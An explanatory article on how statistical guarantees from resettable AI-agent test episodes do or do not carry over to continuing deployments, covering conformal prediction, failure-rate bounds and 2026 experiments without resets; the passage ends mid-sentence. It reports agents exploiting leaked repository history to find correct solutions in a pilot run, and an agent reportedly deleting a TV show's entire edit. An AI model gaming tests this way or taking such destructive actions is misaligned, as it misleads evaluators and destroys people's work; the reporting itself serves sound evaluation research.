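# Statistical guarantees from resettable test episodes and what they say about AI agents deployed in a continuing world

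## How does a test that resets differ from a world that continues?

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by acting on its environment. It takes an action, such as reading a file, changing a database entry or sending an email, and uses the result to choose its next step. Developers mostly test agents in episodes, which are bounded runs from a starting state to an end. Between episodes, a reset restores both the environment and the agent's memory to a starting state, so nothing carries over. After release, the same agent usually works in a continuing world, an environment that nobody resets and where each action changes the state that later actions start from. Results from many reset episodes can support exact statistical guarantees, but whether those guarantees also hold after release depends on what the reset did.

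### The same rules, a different number of starts

The usual mathematical model of both settings is the Markov decision process. The environment is everything the agent acts on, and its state is a description of it at one moment, complete enough to determine the probabilities of what comes next. At each step the agent observes the state s, or part of it, and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and yields a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. The model also includes a distribution ρ from which the first state is drawn.

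Markov decision processes are named for the Markov property, which *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) describes as a limit on the memory of the process. Given the latest state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of the next state. The past still matters through its effect on the present state, so a process with the Markov property can carry damage forward forever. For example, if an agent deleted a customer's record in March, the state in April lacks that record, and the probabilities of what happens next depend on that state.

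Nothing in the transition rule or the policy tells a test apart from a deployment. The difference lies in how often anyone draws from ρ. Reinforcement learning, the training of a policy by trial and error, normally assumes that a fresh starting state is available on demand, and as Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, point out, typical programs use thousands or millions of them. In the alternative that they define, the environment starts from ρ exactly once and then runs on without end. They also describe the ground in between. Suppose that at every step, with a small probability ε, somebody intervenes and puts the environment back to a state from ρ:

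p̃(· | s, a) = (1 − ε) p(· | s, a) + ε ρ(·)

A reset then comes every 1/ε steps on average. Common benchmarks reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, so ε is between 0.001 and 0.01 and a robot runs for a few seconds or minutes between resets. If an operator steps in only every few hours or days, ε is between one in a million and one in 100,000, and if nobody ever resets the world, ε is zero.

The measure of performance changes with the setting. For a household robot, Sharma and colleagues contrast how well it cleans a messy home from a fresh start with how clean the home stays over the robot's working life, which they measure as average reward per step. A single lifetime without resets is the older idea. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as in some sense the default in the standard theory, though researchers study it less often in benchmarks.

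Tests of language-model agents follow the same pattern under other names. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a trial as one attempt at a task and the outcome as the state of the environment when the trial ends. A trial is therefore an episode. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is such a test for customer service. Its retail version has a database of 500 users and 1,000 orders. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent reads and writes the database through software tools. A program then checks whether the database matches the single correct result. The next trial starts from the original database.

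Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, call this arrangement the episodic contract. It lets a designer judge the agent's behavior from the current prompt and tool calls alone, because nothing earlier can have any effect. Their survey covers agents for which this reasoning fails because they keep state between requests, however long they run. This includes an agent that wakes once a day and reads the notes it left yesterday, but not one that runs around the clock and loses all state between requests.

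A reset can also be incomplete. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous trials. Leftover files, cached data or a shortage of memory can make several trials fail for the same reason. Those trials are not independent, even though their results are recorded separately.

### When order carries no information

A good reset makes test episodes exchangeable. Random quantities X₁, …, Xₙ are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are the simplest case. Conformal prediction, a method that uses past scores to set a threshold that a new score will rarely exceed, relies on exchangeability.

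Suppose we run three reset trials of an agent that manages customer records, and each trial fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that only the first trial fails is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, which is also the probability that only the second fails, or only the third. If exactly one trial fails, it is equally likely to be any of the three, so shuffling the results would lose no information.

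Suppose the agent now does three tasks in one session with no reset. It merges duplicate customer entries, sends invoices to the merged entries, and then corrects an unrelated phone number. Each task would fail with probability 0.1 if it started from a clean copy of the database, but if the merge fails, the invoice task fails half the time. The probability that only the first task fails is now 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045, while the probability that only the second fails is still 0.081. The order of successes and failures therefore affects the probability of a result. The invoice task's overall failure rate has also risen, to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14, although the agent itself has not changed.

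Resets alone do not make trials exchangeable, however. If a tester runs the easy tasks first and the hard ones last, position predicts the result even though every trial starts clean. Exchangeability also requires the tester to choose tasks in the same random way each time, or shuffle them, and to leave the agent unchanged throughout. Carry-over, meanwhile, does not always destroy exchangeability. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and after each draw we return the ball together with another of the same colour. Every draw permanently changes the urn, yet red-then-blue and blue-then-red each have probability 1/2 × 1/3, and the same symmetry holds for longer sequences. Trials are exchangeable when the order of the results does not affect their joint probability, and there is no particular reason to expect this in a session of real office work.

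Testers of agents already lean on exchangeability, often without the word. Yao and colleagues report the chance that k trials of the same task all succeed. Given n trials with c successes, they estimate it by

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. This is the share of all groups of k trials that contain only successes. With three successes in four trials and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs qualify, so the estimate is one half. Yao and colleagues assume independent, identically distributed trials, but exchangeability is enough here, since any group of k trials then stands in equally well for any other. Multiplication asks for more. When Anthropic takes a success rate of 75 percent and gets about 42 percent for three successes in a row, the calculation needs independence. In the session with the invoices neither condition holds. The pairs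 are no longer alike, and the rate for three clean tasks is no longer a simple power of the rate for one.

### Four differences under one name

The term "no resets" covers at least four different conditions, and a method that deals with one of them may do nothing about the others.

The most obvious difference is that state carries over from one task to the next in a continuing world. The database at the start of task 500 is in whatever state the first 499 tasks, and everyone else with access, left it. State can change even if the agent makes no mistakes or does nothing at all. For example, the addresses an agent looks up go out of date as customers move house, even if the agent never edits them. Changes that carry over can still be reversible. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021), which studies learning with few resets, considers only reversible environments and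 leaves irreversible states to future work.

Influence goes a step further, because the agent helps to produce its own data. An agent that wrongly merges two customers' records will later receive their complaints, so the requests it meets in June depend in part on its policy in May. Influence requires something that persists between tasks, but this may be a small part of the setting. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents up to 40 tasks in a row from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues. The conversation and the agent's home directory persisted, while the code repository was reset to the right starting version before each task. An agent's misleading notes could therefore affect its later tasks, but any damage it did to the repository could not.

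An agent can also make changes that nobody can undo. In the simulated robot tasks of *Leave no Trace* (2017), catching a ball in a cup is completely reversible, but a robot that pushes a puck can knock it out of its workspace, where the puck stays until a hard reset. Permanent changes can happen in short tests too. In the retail test by Yao and colleagues, the agent can cancel or modify a pending order only once, so a wrong cancellation is final until the next reset. Many permanent changes are harmless, such as mixing cream into coffee, an example Dai gives. Dai therefore asks whether the agent can still achieve the best long-run average reward, rather than whether it can return to the old state. The worrying case is the trap, a set of states with low reward and no way out.

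Outside the laboratory, an agent may destroy somebody's work. In *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, Landymore (2026) described an agent that reportedly deleted the whole final cut of a Swedish reality competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server, and the deletion erased months of work.

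The remaining difference is more about the evidence than the world. A thousand reset trials give a thousand samples of what happens from the starting state, but a year of service is only one sample of such a year, however many tasks it contains, and nobody can run it again. An agent that forecasts a firm's sales and changes nothing has this problem too, since the firm has only one sales history. There can also be many histories to learn from when actions can't be undone. In a medical trial that Dai considers, each patient is a separate trajectory and new patients keep arriving, though a doctor may be unable to take back a treatment. A company that gave each of 200 branches its own agent and separate records would be in a similar position.

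### A thousand trials and a thousand tasks

Suppose a firm uses an agent to correct addresses, merge duplicates, close accounts and delete entries it should no longer keep in its customer records. Before release, the firm runs 1,000 trials. For each one, engineers restore the same copy of the database, clear the agent's memory and draw one request at random from a large pool of past requests. When the trial ends, a program compares the database with the correct result and scores the trial by the number of records that are wrong or missing. The starting copy, the agent and the way of drawing requests are the same every time, so the 1,000 scores are exchangeable if the resets are complete.

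In service the agent also handles 1,000 tasks, but it does them in a row on the live system over a year. Nobody restores the database between tasks, and the agent keeps its notes. A wrong merge in the second week is still there in the thirtieth, and by then it may have changed what customers ask for. A deletion without a backup is permanent. The year happens only once. Dai makes the same distinction for robots. During development people replace worn parts and clear the workspace, but the trained policy has no resets in deployment.

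The trials can support probability statements about a single case, an average or a whole run. One might say that the score of the next trial exceeds a stated limit with probability at most 1 percent. Another might give the average number of damaged records to expect per trial over the next 1,000 trials. For a whole run, if each trial independently has a 0.1 percent chance of destroying a record, the probability that 1,000 trials destroy none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

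Replacing "trial" with "task" turns each of these statements into one about the year in service. Which of them are still true, and what must the firm assume about the agent, the database and the customers for each one to be true? The reset justified the original statements, so these assumptions must justify the new ones in its place. It also matters whether the firm could discover that an assumption is false before the year is over.

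## What does a guarantee from reset episodes promise?

A tester can apply conformal prediction to the customer-records agent's 1,000 trial scores to set a limit for the next trial's score, without knowing how the scores are distributed. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s on. In its most common version, split conformal prediction, the tester uses one part of the data to build the scoring rule and a separate part, the calibration episodes, to set the threshold.

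### A threshold from ranks

Suppose a tester has scores from 99 calibration episodes and wants to set a threshold for the score of one new episode. If the 100 episodes are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 10 percent chance of being among the ten largest. It is among the ten largest exactly when it exceeds the 90th smallest calibration score. A tester who accepts an error rate alpha (α) of 0.1 can therefore use that calibration score as the threshold, which is known before the new episode starts.

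With n calibration episodes, the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The new score then exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. Ties can only make this probability smaller. For the firm's 1,000 trials and an α of 1 percent, k is 991. If the 991st smallest score is four damaged records, the next trial damages more than four with probability at most 1 percent.

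The argument makes no assumption about how good the agent is. A careless agent gets a higher threshold than a careful one. But the tester has to fix the scoring rule before looking at the calibration scores. If the tester adjusts the rule until those scores look low, they have been treated differently from the new score, and the ranks are no longer equally likely.

The number of episodes limits how small α can be. With 99 episodes and an α of 0.005, k is 100, but there is no 100th calibration score, so the threshold has to be infinite and the guarantee, though true, is useless. The smallest useful α is 1/(n + 1), for which the threshold is the largest calibration score. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, that no calibration set of size n can support a claim with a smaller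 α, however reliable the agent is. An α of 0.001 requires at least 999 calibration episodes.

Often the tester cares about how large a loss is, as well as whether it crosses a line. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to the average of any loss that has a known maximum B and never increases as some control setting λ becomes stricter. For the firm, λ could be how readily the agent hands a request to a human, and the loss could be the share of affected records that the agent damages. The tester chooses the least strict λ for which

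(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The new episode's loss is unknown, so the formula uses the maximum loss, B, in its place. With 99 episodes, a maximum loss of 1 and an α of 0.1, the calibration losses may add up to at most 9. The new episode's expected loss is then at most α. The proof compares the real tester with a hypothetical one who knows all n + 1 losses and chooses the least strict λ that keeps their average at or below α. By exchangeability, the new episode's expected loss under that λ equals that average. The real tester's λ is at least as strict, so the expected loss is no higher. This last step fails if a stricter setting can increase the loss, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then be arbitrarily close to B. A later paper, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), traces the guarantee to a more general property, stability, which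 roughly means that the choice of λ depends little on any single episode.

### The whole episode as one data point

The steps within an agent's task are not exchangeable, because each step depends on the ones before it. The rank argument still works because it uses only one number per episode and places no condition on the steps within it. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) applies this argument to a controller that has to estimate the state of the system it controls. The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as complete runs are exchangeable.

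A threshold for single steps gives a much weaker guarantee. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a monitor for robots, sets the threshold to target a false-alarm rate of 10 percent per step and states that it does not offer a clean guarantee for whole runs. If steps were independent, a run of 20 steps at that rate would have an 88 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented an early application to language models, a robot planning system called KnowNo. At each step, a language model lists several possible next actions and gives each a confidence. The robot discards the options below a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a human to choose. To set the threshold, Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios with known correct actions and scored each by the lowest confidence the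 model gave to a correct action at any step. If this score clears the threshold, the correct action stays on the list at every step. The robot can therefore apply the threshold one step at a time, without knowing what comes later, and the guarantee still covers the whole plan.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, of which the language model knew only some. The target was a correct plan in 75 percent of trials. Over 50 trials, the arm's plan was correct in 76 percent, compared with 41 percent when it never asked for help. To reach 76 percent, it asked for help at least once in 92 percent of the trials. In a second experiment, in an office kitchen, the target was 85 percent and the plan was correct in 87 percent of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76 percent. The guarantee covers the choice of actions and assumes that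 the robot can carry them out and that the human answers correctly. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model in the kitchen scenarios with GPT-3.5, a worse model that was strongly biased towards certain answer letters, plans were still correct 87 percent of the time because the rate of asking for help rose from 67 to 86 percent.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply conformal risk control to agents that search documents and call software tools. Each step j of a run gets a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, and the scores combine into

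S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T),

where T is the number of steps. Three steps with risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 give a total of about 0.6, so S is high if one step is very risky or if several are moderately risky. The system accepts the run if S is at or below a threshold. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by searching again or sending the case to a human. The loss is the degree of failure that a later audit finds in an accepted run. A run in which the system intervenes has a loss of zero.

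They compared this whole-run rule with one that scores only the final answer, at a target of 8 percent. In one test, they used SQuAD, a public collection of questions with passages that answer them, and made the right passage harder to find after calibration. The final-answer rule then had an average loss of 31.7 percent, while the whole-run rule's was almost zero. The whole-run rule intervened more often, in 68 percent of runs overall compared with 45 percent. After a similar change in a simulated test with documents and tools, the final-answer rule had a loss of 10.4 percent and intervened in 75 percent of runs, while the whole-run rule had a loss of 0.4 percent and intervened in 81 percent. An agent can give a confident answer based on the wrong document, and a score for the answer alone will often miss this.

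These results come from after the change, when calibration runs and new runs were no longer exchangeable, so the exact theorem does not explain them. Opoku and Banahene also prove an approximate bound that reweights old runs and adds an allowance for drift. In the simulated test, their median estimate of this allowance was 0.675 and the observed loss was 0.003, so the method performed far better than the bound guaranteed.

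What the 8 percent means for a firm also depends on how the loss is defined. The guarantee limits runs that are both accepted and faulty to 8 percent of all runs. If the system accepts only 15 percent of runs, more than half of those could be faulty without breaking the guarantee. A manager who sees only the accepted runs might expect 8 percent of them to be faulty, but that would require a much stronger guarantee.

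Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, add a conformal layer to a trained policy to warn of failures, and the user chooses how far ahead the warning should come. They prove that, for any policy, the rate of failures without such a warning stays below any limit the user sets, as long as calibration and test episodes are exchangeable. An alarm that always rings would also satisfy this guarantee, so they train the layer to give few false alarms. In small Markov processes, where they could compute the best possible false-alarm rate, the layer came close to it. They also tested it on simulated walking humanoids and on quadcopters that avoid obstacles. When they deliberately broke exchangeability, they saw "relatively graceful degradation" in the rate of failures without warning. This result is encouraging for deployments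 that differ from testing about as much as in these experiments. However, it sets no limit on how high the rate can get, and in a continuing world the difference from testing may keep growing.

Guarantees about missed failures can require many failures. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a threshold for a robot that might spill something. Each calibration run that ended in a spill provides one score, based on a predictive model's estimate of how likely a failure was just before the spill. The threshold limits the probability of accepting an action that causes a spill to at most α. Because n counts only the runs with spills, nine spills cannot support a miss rate below 10 percent, even if the robot completed thousands of clean runs. Clean runs are much easier to collect, but a threshold based on them limits only the rate of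 false alarms.

### What the probability averages over

Suppose the firm's threshold is four damaged records. The guarantee is marginal, which means that its probability accounts for the random draw of the calibration trials as well as the new one. If the firm repeated the whole procedure many times, each time running 1,000 fresh trials, computing a new threshold and then running one more trial, the last trial would exceed its threshold in at most 1 percent of repetitions, on average. This is weaker than a guarantee that every future request has at most a 1 percent chance of damaging more than four records.

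In practice the firm calibrates once and keeps the threshold, which may be too low by bad luck. With 99 independent episodes and an α of 0.1, the true rate at which new episodes exceed the threshold averages 10 percent, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets. A firm could easily have a threshold that 13 percent of new episodes exceed, and it could not tell this from the calibration scores. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports an experiment in which the conformal failure predictors met the bound on average, but many individual predictors did not.

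A more cautious threshold solves this problem. Ren and colleagues wanted 99 percent confidence that their particular set of 400 scenarios would give the promised success rate. For a target of 85 percent, this means calibrating for an error rate of about 11 percent instead of 15. The calculation assumes independent draws, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability, but a tester can usually satisfy it by resetting properly and picking tasks at random.

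The guarantee also averages over kinds of request. If 1 percent of the firm's requests are deletions, every deletion could exceed the threshold while every address correction stays below it, and the overall rate would still be 1 percent. The firm could calibrate deletions separately, but 1,000 random trials would contain only about ten deletions, and ten episodes cannot support an α below 1/11, or about 9 percent. A useful guarantee for deletions would need hundreds of deletion trials. A guarantee for each particular request is generally impossible without assumptions about the distribution. If requests vary continuously, a method with such a guarantee would almost always have to give infinite limits.

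### Which deployed episodes qualify

The guarantee covers an episode in service only if that episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes. In practice, its start must come from the same distribution as the starts in testing, and nothing may carry over into it from earlier episodes.

The start includes the request, the state of the database, the version of the agent and the behavior of anyone the agent deals with. Testers often relax this condition. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a common practice in robotics of calibrating a monitor on familiar tasks and then using it on new ones. Exchangeability then holds only approximately, and the evidence for the monitor is that its scores look similar on both kinds of task. Starts can also change gradually. According to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), worn hardware, drifting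 sensors and changes in how operators behave all weaken the guarantee for a two-armed robot, and a long deployment may need new thresholds. An update to a language model also weakens the guarantee, but does so suddenly.

Carry-over invalidates the rank argument even if the requests never change. Suppose the agent had kept its notes throughout the 1,000 trials. The next trial would start with more notes than any before it, so its score would tend to be unusually low if the notes were useful and unusually high if they were misleading. Either way, its rank would no longer be equally likely to take any value.

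In the firm's year of service, the first task can meet both conditions, because it starts from the same database as the trials, with an empty memory, and its request may come from the same mix. The second task starts from a database that the first task has changed. Even if the first task only corrected one phone number, the theorem no longer applies exactly, and it has no term for how small the difference is. Weighted conformal methods try to correct for known differences of this kind.

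The firm can check much of this by comparing the live database and the agent's memory with the starting copy, and this month's requests with the test pool. The scores are harder to check, because the program that scores a trial uses the correct final database, which nobody has once the agent is in service. An error may therefore stay hidden until a customer complains.

### From one episode to a thousand

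A guarantee for the next episode does not cover the next thousand. Suppose the firm runs 3,000 independent reset trials and none of them destroys a record. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent and smaller when p is higher. Statisticians therefore call 0.1 percent the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. For any large number n of trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

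The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero, but 3,000 trials without a failure cannot rule out a rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, the chance of no failure in 1,000 further independent episodes is the 37 percent calculated earlier, so the chance of at least one is 63 percent.

To have a 99 percent chance of no failures in 1,000 episodes, the agent needs a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000. To show that rate at 95 percent confidence, the firm would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, or 300 for each episode in service.

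The rule of three requires trials to be independent, not just exchangeable. Suppose the agent version under test has either a hidden fault that makes every trial fail or no fault. The results are exchangeable because they are all the same, but 3,000 successes provide no more information than one.

After release, dependence between episodes affects some statements and not others. Suppose each of 1,000 episodes fails with probability 0.1 percent. The expected number of failures is one, however the episodes influence each other, because it is always the sum of the separate probabilities. That sum is also an upper limit on the probability of at least one failure (the union bound). Here the limit is 1, which is useless, but with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per episode it is 1 percent.

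The figure of 63 percent assumes that episodes fail independently. If all 1,000 episodes fail together or not at all, the probability of any failure is only 0.1 percent, but a failure then means losing everything. If exactly one episode fails each year, at a random point, the probability is 100 percent. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. A firm that could repair one damaged record a year but could not survive the loss of its whole database would need to know which case it is in, and it cannot learn this from the failure rate of a single episode.

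If the firm uses one conformal threshold for 1,000 new episodes with an α of 1 percent, it should expect at most ten of them to exceed the threshold, provided each is exchangeable with the calibration episodes. The number will vary more than it would for 1,000 independent events at a known rate of 1 percent, because the exceedances all depend on the same threshold. If it happens to be too low, every episode is more likely to exceed it.

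The expected count and the union bound both hold when episodes are dependent, but they assume that each episode's failure rate stays within its limit. Carry-over changes those rates as well as making the episodes dependent. In the earlier example of the merge and the invoices, a failed merge raised the next task's failure rate from 10 to 14 percent. A firm that added up the rates from clean trials would expect 30 failures per 100 sessions of three tasks, but the correct number is 34.

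### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

Engineers faced the problem of proving very low failure rates long before language-model agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies in parallel they would still wait 114 years. Fixing faults during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to fit a standard model of how reliability improves as faults are fixed. For one program, they estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would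 take about 340,000 years.

The problem is less severe for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. If the system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because it does not describe aircraft control, but it is closer to how an office agent works. A firm can run many reset trials at once, so 300,000 trials may be expensive but possible. Somebody still has to decide whether each result is correct, which can take longer than the trial.

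Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a clean record should give to an observer who starts with no opinion. They assumed a constant failure rate and tests that represent real use. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has a 50 percent chance of working for another 1,000. By the same reasoning, 3,000 clean episodes give a 75 percent chance that the next 1,000 will be clean too. This is much higher than the 37 percent that follows from a failure rate of 0.1 percent, because the observer also gives weight to the possibility that the rate is lower. The firm would still have a 25 percent chance of at least one failure during the year.

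To give the system an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, the same observer would first need to see it run that long without failure. Fewer hours would be enough only if the observer started with a strong belief that the system is reliable, and that belief can't come from the tests. Littlewood and Strigini looked at other sources for it, such as the record of the development method, and found that they added only modest confidence. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

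The retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) recalls that requirements of this size for safety-critical systems prompted the original paper. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing for software but accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

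All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant. Butler and Finelli point out in a footnote that a system whose rate changes over time needs even more testing. Testers would have to put the system into a random state that fits a chosen moment in the mission, test it there, and repeat this for every other moment of interest. For the customer-records agent, this means starting trials from the database and notes as they might be in the thirtieth week, and nobody knows before release what those will look like.

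## How do agents behave when the resets are removed?

Researchers can measure the effect of removing resets by giving an agent the same tasks twice, once with a reset before every task and once in a single long session. If nothing else differs, any systematic difference in the results comes from what carried over from earlier tasks. Several groups made such comparisons in 2026, using simulated workplaces, phones and software projects.

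### The same tasks in one session

Froger and colleagues at Meta, whose coding test came up earlier, ran the most detailed comparison. Besides SWE-Bench Pro, they used GAIA2, a benchmark in which the agent is a personal assistant on a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. The agent has to find information in GAIA2's Search tasks and change something in its Execution tasks.

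In the independent condition, each task started in a fresh session. In the sequential condition, the agent worked through up to 20 consecutive GAIA2 tasks or up to 40 consecutive SWE-Bench Pro tasks and kept its conversation and files. On GAIA2 the phone's state also persisted, so a message sent to the wrong person in the second task was still there in the tenth. Both conditions used the same tasks and grading, so each task served as its own control. Froger and colleagues ran every GAIA2 task five times and every SWE-Bench Pro task three times per condition, and each repeat of a sequence began from a clean state.

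Even a correctly completed task can spoil a later one. For example, if one request deletes a meeting, a later request to move that meeting makes no sense. Froger and colleagues ordered the tasks to avoid such conflicts and had to drop 65 of the 160 Execution tasks because they did not fit. They left the agent's own mistakes in place, so the experiment measures the effect of the agent's history without the contradictory requests that a real office would add.

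The models tested were Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek's v4 Pro. In each table cell, the first number is the change in the average success rate when the resets were removed, in percentage points. The second is the change in the share of tasks that succeeded in every repeat.

| Model | GAIA2 Search | GAIA2 Execution | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −1.4 / −1.2 | −3.0 / −6.3 | −0.8 / −4.0 |
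| GPT-5.4 | +1.9 / +5.0 | −2.7 / −13.7 | −0.2 / −7.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | −5.3 / −16.3 | −6.3 / −8.4 | −6.1 / −10.7 |

Without resets, Opus 4.6 lost an average of 1.7 points over the three tests, GPT-5.4 lost 0.3, and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9. With resets, the three models scored between 50.4 and 53.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, so they would have looked about equal on an ordinary test. DeepSeek's loss on Execution has a margin of error of 7.5 points and could be due to chance, but its losses on the other two tests are larger than their margins.

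The share of tasks that agents solved in every repeat fell in eight of the nine cases, including some where the average success rate hardly moved. On Execution, GPT-5.4's average fell by only 2.7 points, and the share of tasks it solved at least once stayed at 89.5 percent, but the share it solved all five times fell from 47.4 to 33.7 percent. The average can stay the same while fewer tasks are solved every time. For example, an agent that tries two tasks three times each succeeds in four of six attempts if it solves one task three times and the other once, or if it solves each task twice, but only in the first case does it solve any task every time. A plausible cause of the drop is that each run of a sequence builds up its own history, which adds variation that fresh starts remove.

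Froger and colleagues give no margins of error for these all-repeat figures, and the one for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro should be treated with caution. They report that 36.9 percent of tasks succeeded in all three sequential runs and 60.2 percent in at least one. If so, the average success rate can be at most 52.4 percent, but they report 53.6 percent. The figures may come from slightly different sets of runs.

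All three models also worked less on each task when they kept their history, producing 20 to 60 percent less text. On GAIA2 the reduction began with the second task, long before the session was too long for the model to read at once. Froger and colleagues found no clear relation on GAIA2 between a task's place in the sequence and its change in performance, so the agents did not simply get steadily worse as the session went on.

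The size of the effect depended on the context window, a software setting that limits how much text a model can take into account at once. When the window fills up, the agent's software replaces older history with a summary. The results in the table are for a window of 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). On SWE-Bench Pro with a window of a million tokens, which let the agents keep nearly their whole history, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points lower in sequence than in independent runs, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points lower and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 points lower. On GAIA2 Search with only 32,000 tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 5.6 points higher in sequence than with resets. A firm that changes this setting after testing is therefore using a different agent from the one it tested, even if the model is the same.

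### A contact list that stops at 130

In one GAIA2 sequence, an agent wrote a short program that fetched the phone's contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The program stayed in the agent's home directory, and the agent reused it in later tasks. If a phone holds more than 130 contacts, such a program misses the rest without giving the agent any sign that its list is incomplete.

Froger and colleagues looked at 1,574 sequential runs in which agents automated this kind of page-by-page fetching. The agents succeeded in 77.2 percent of runs when the program had a fixed limit and in 86.7 percent when it checked that it had fetched everything. The comparison pools different models and tasks, and an agent that writes careful programs may be more careful in other ways, so the fixed limit may not explain the whole gap. Without resets, a bad limit can spoil every later task in the session that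 needs the contacts, not just the task for which the agent wrote it, so those failures are correlated.

Agents can carry over shortcuts as well as errors. Froger and colleagues excluded a pilot run on SWE-Bench Pro because their faulty software setup gave agents access to the repositories' hidden history, which included the correct solutions. In the sequential condition, agents learned from the early tasks to look there, and by the third task they succeeded every time. No agent used this shortcut in the independent condition, where each reset erased what the agent had discovered.

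This pilot is a small piece of evidence that reset trials can miss failures that occur in continuing sessions. By the rule of three described earlier, 3,000 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate. But if an agent finds a shortcut only by building on what it learned in previous tasks, 3,000 reset trials may contain no case of it. The bound would then be correct for reset trials but would not apply to a session without resets. The success rate would not reveal the problem either, since it rose in the pilot.

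### Training without resets

Froger and colleagues then tested whether training could reduce the losses. They used a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, which solved 45.8 percent of SWE-Bench Pro tasks with resets and only 25.6 percent in sequence. One copy received ordinary reinforcement learning on 9,600 assistant tasks, each from a fresh start. Another copy received Sequential RL, which grouped the same tasks into runs of six without a reset. Each run began with a saved session of about 100,000 tokens, containing both successes and failures. The reward for each task was 85 percent its own result and 15 percent the average result of the later tasks in the run, so the model was also rewarded for leaving the session in good order.

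None of the training tasks involved software engineering. After ordinary training, the model scored 46.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro with resets and 24.4 percent in sequence, about the same as before training. After Sequential RL, it scored 48.0 and 42.0 percent, which cut the gap from 20.2 points to 6.0. Most of the improvement seems to come from practice with long histories. A third copy that trained on single tasks after the same saved sessions reached 41.3 percent in sequence, though it wrote much more text.

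On GAIA2 Execution, ordinary training raised the score with resets from 86.1 to 88.6 percent and lowered the score in sequence from 84.4 to 82.1 percent. These changes are within the margins of error, but a tester who saw only the reset trials would pick the trained version, which may be worse in deployment.

### When keeping state helps

An agent can do much worse when its memory is cleared between tasks than when it is kept. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, tested 20 models in 18 simulated workplaces, such as a cinema's booking system and a clinic's appointment system. In each workplace an agent did 16 to 32 tasks in a row, once with the notes and history from its earlier tasks and once with this memory cleared before every task. Changes to the workplace persisted between tasks in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the agent's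 memory.

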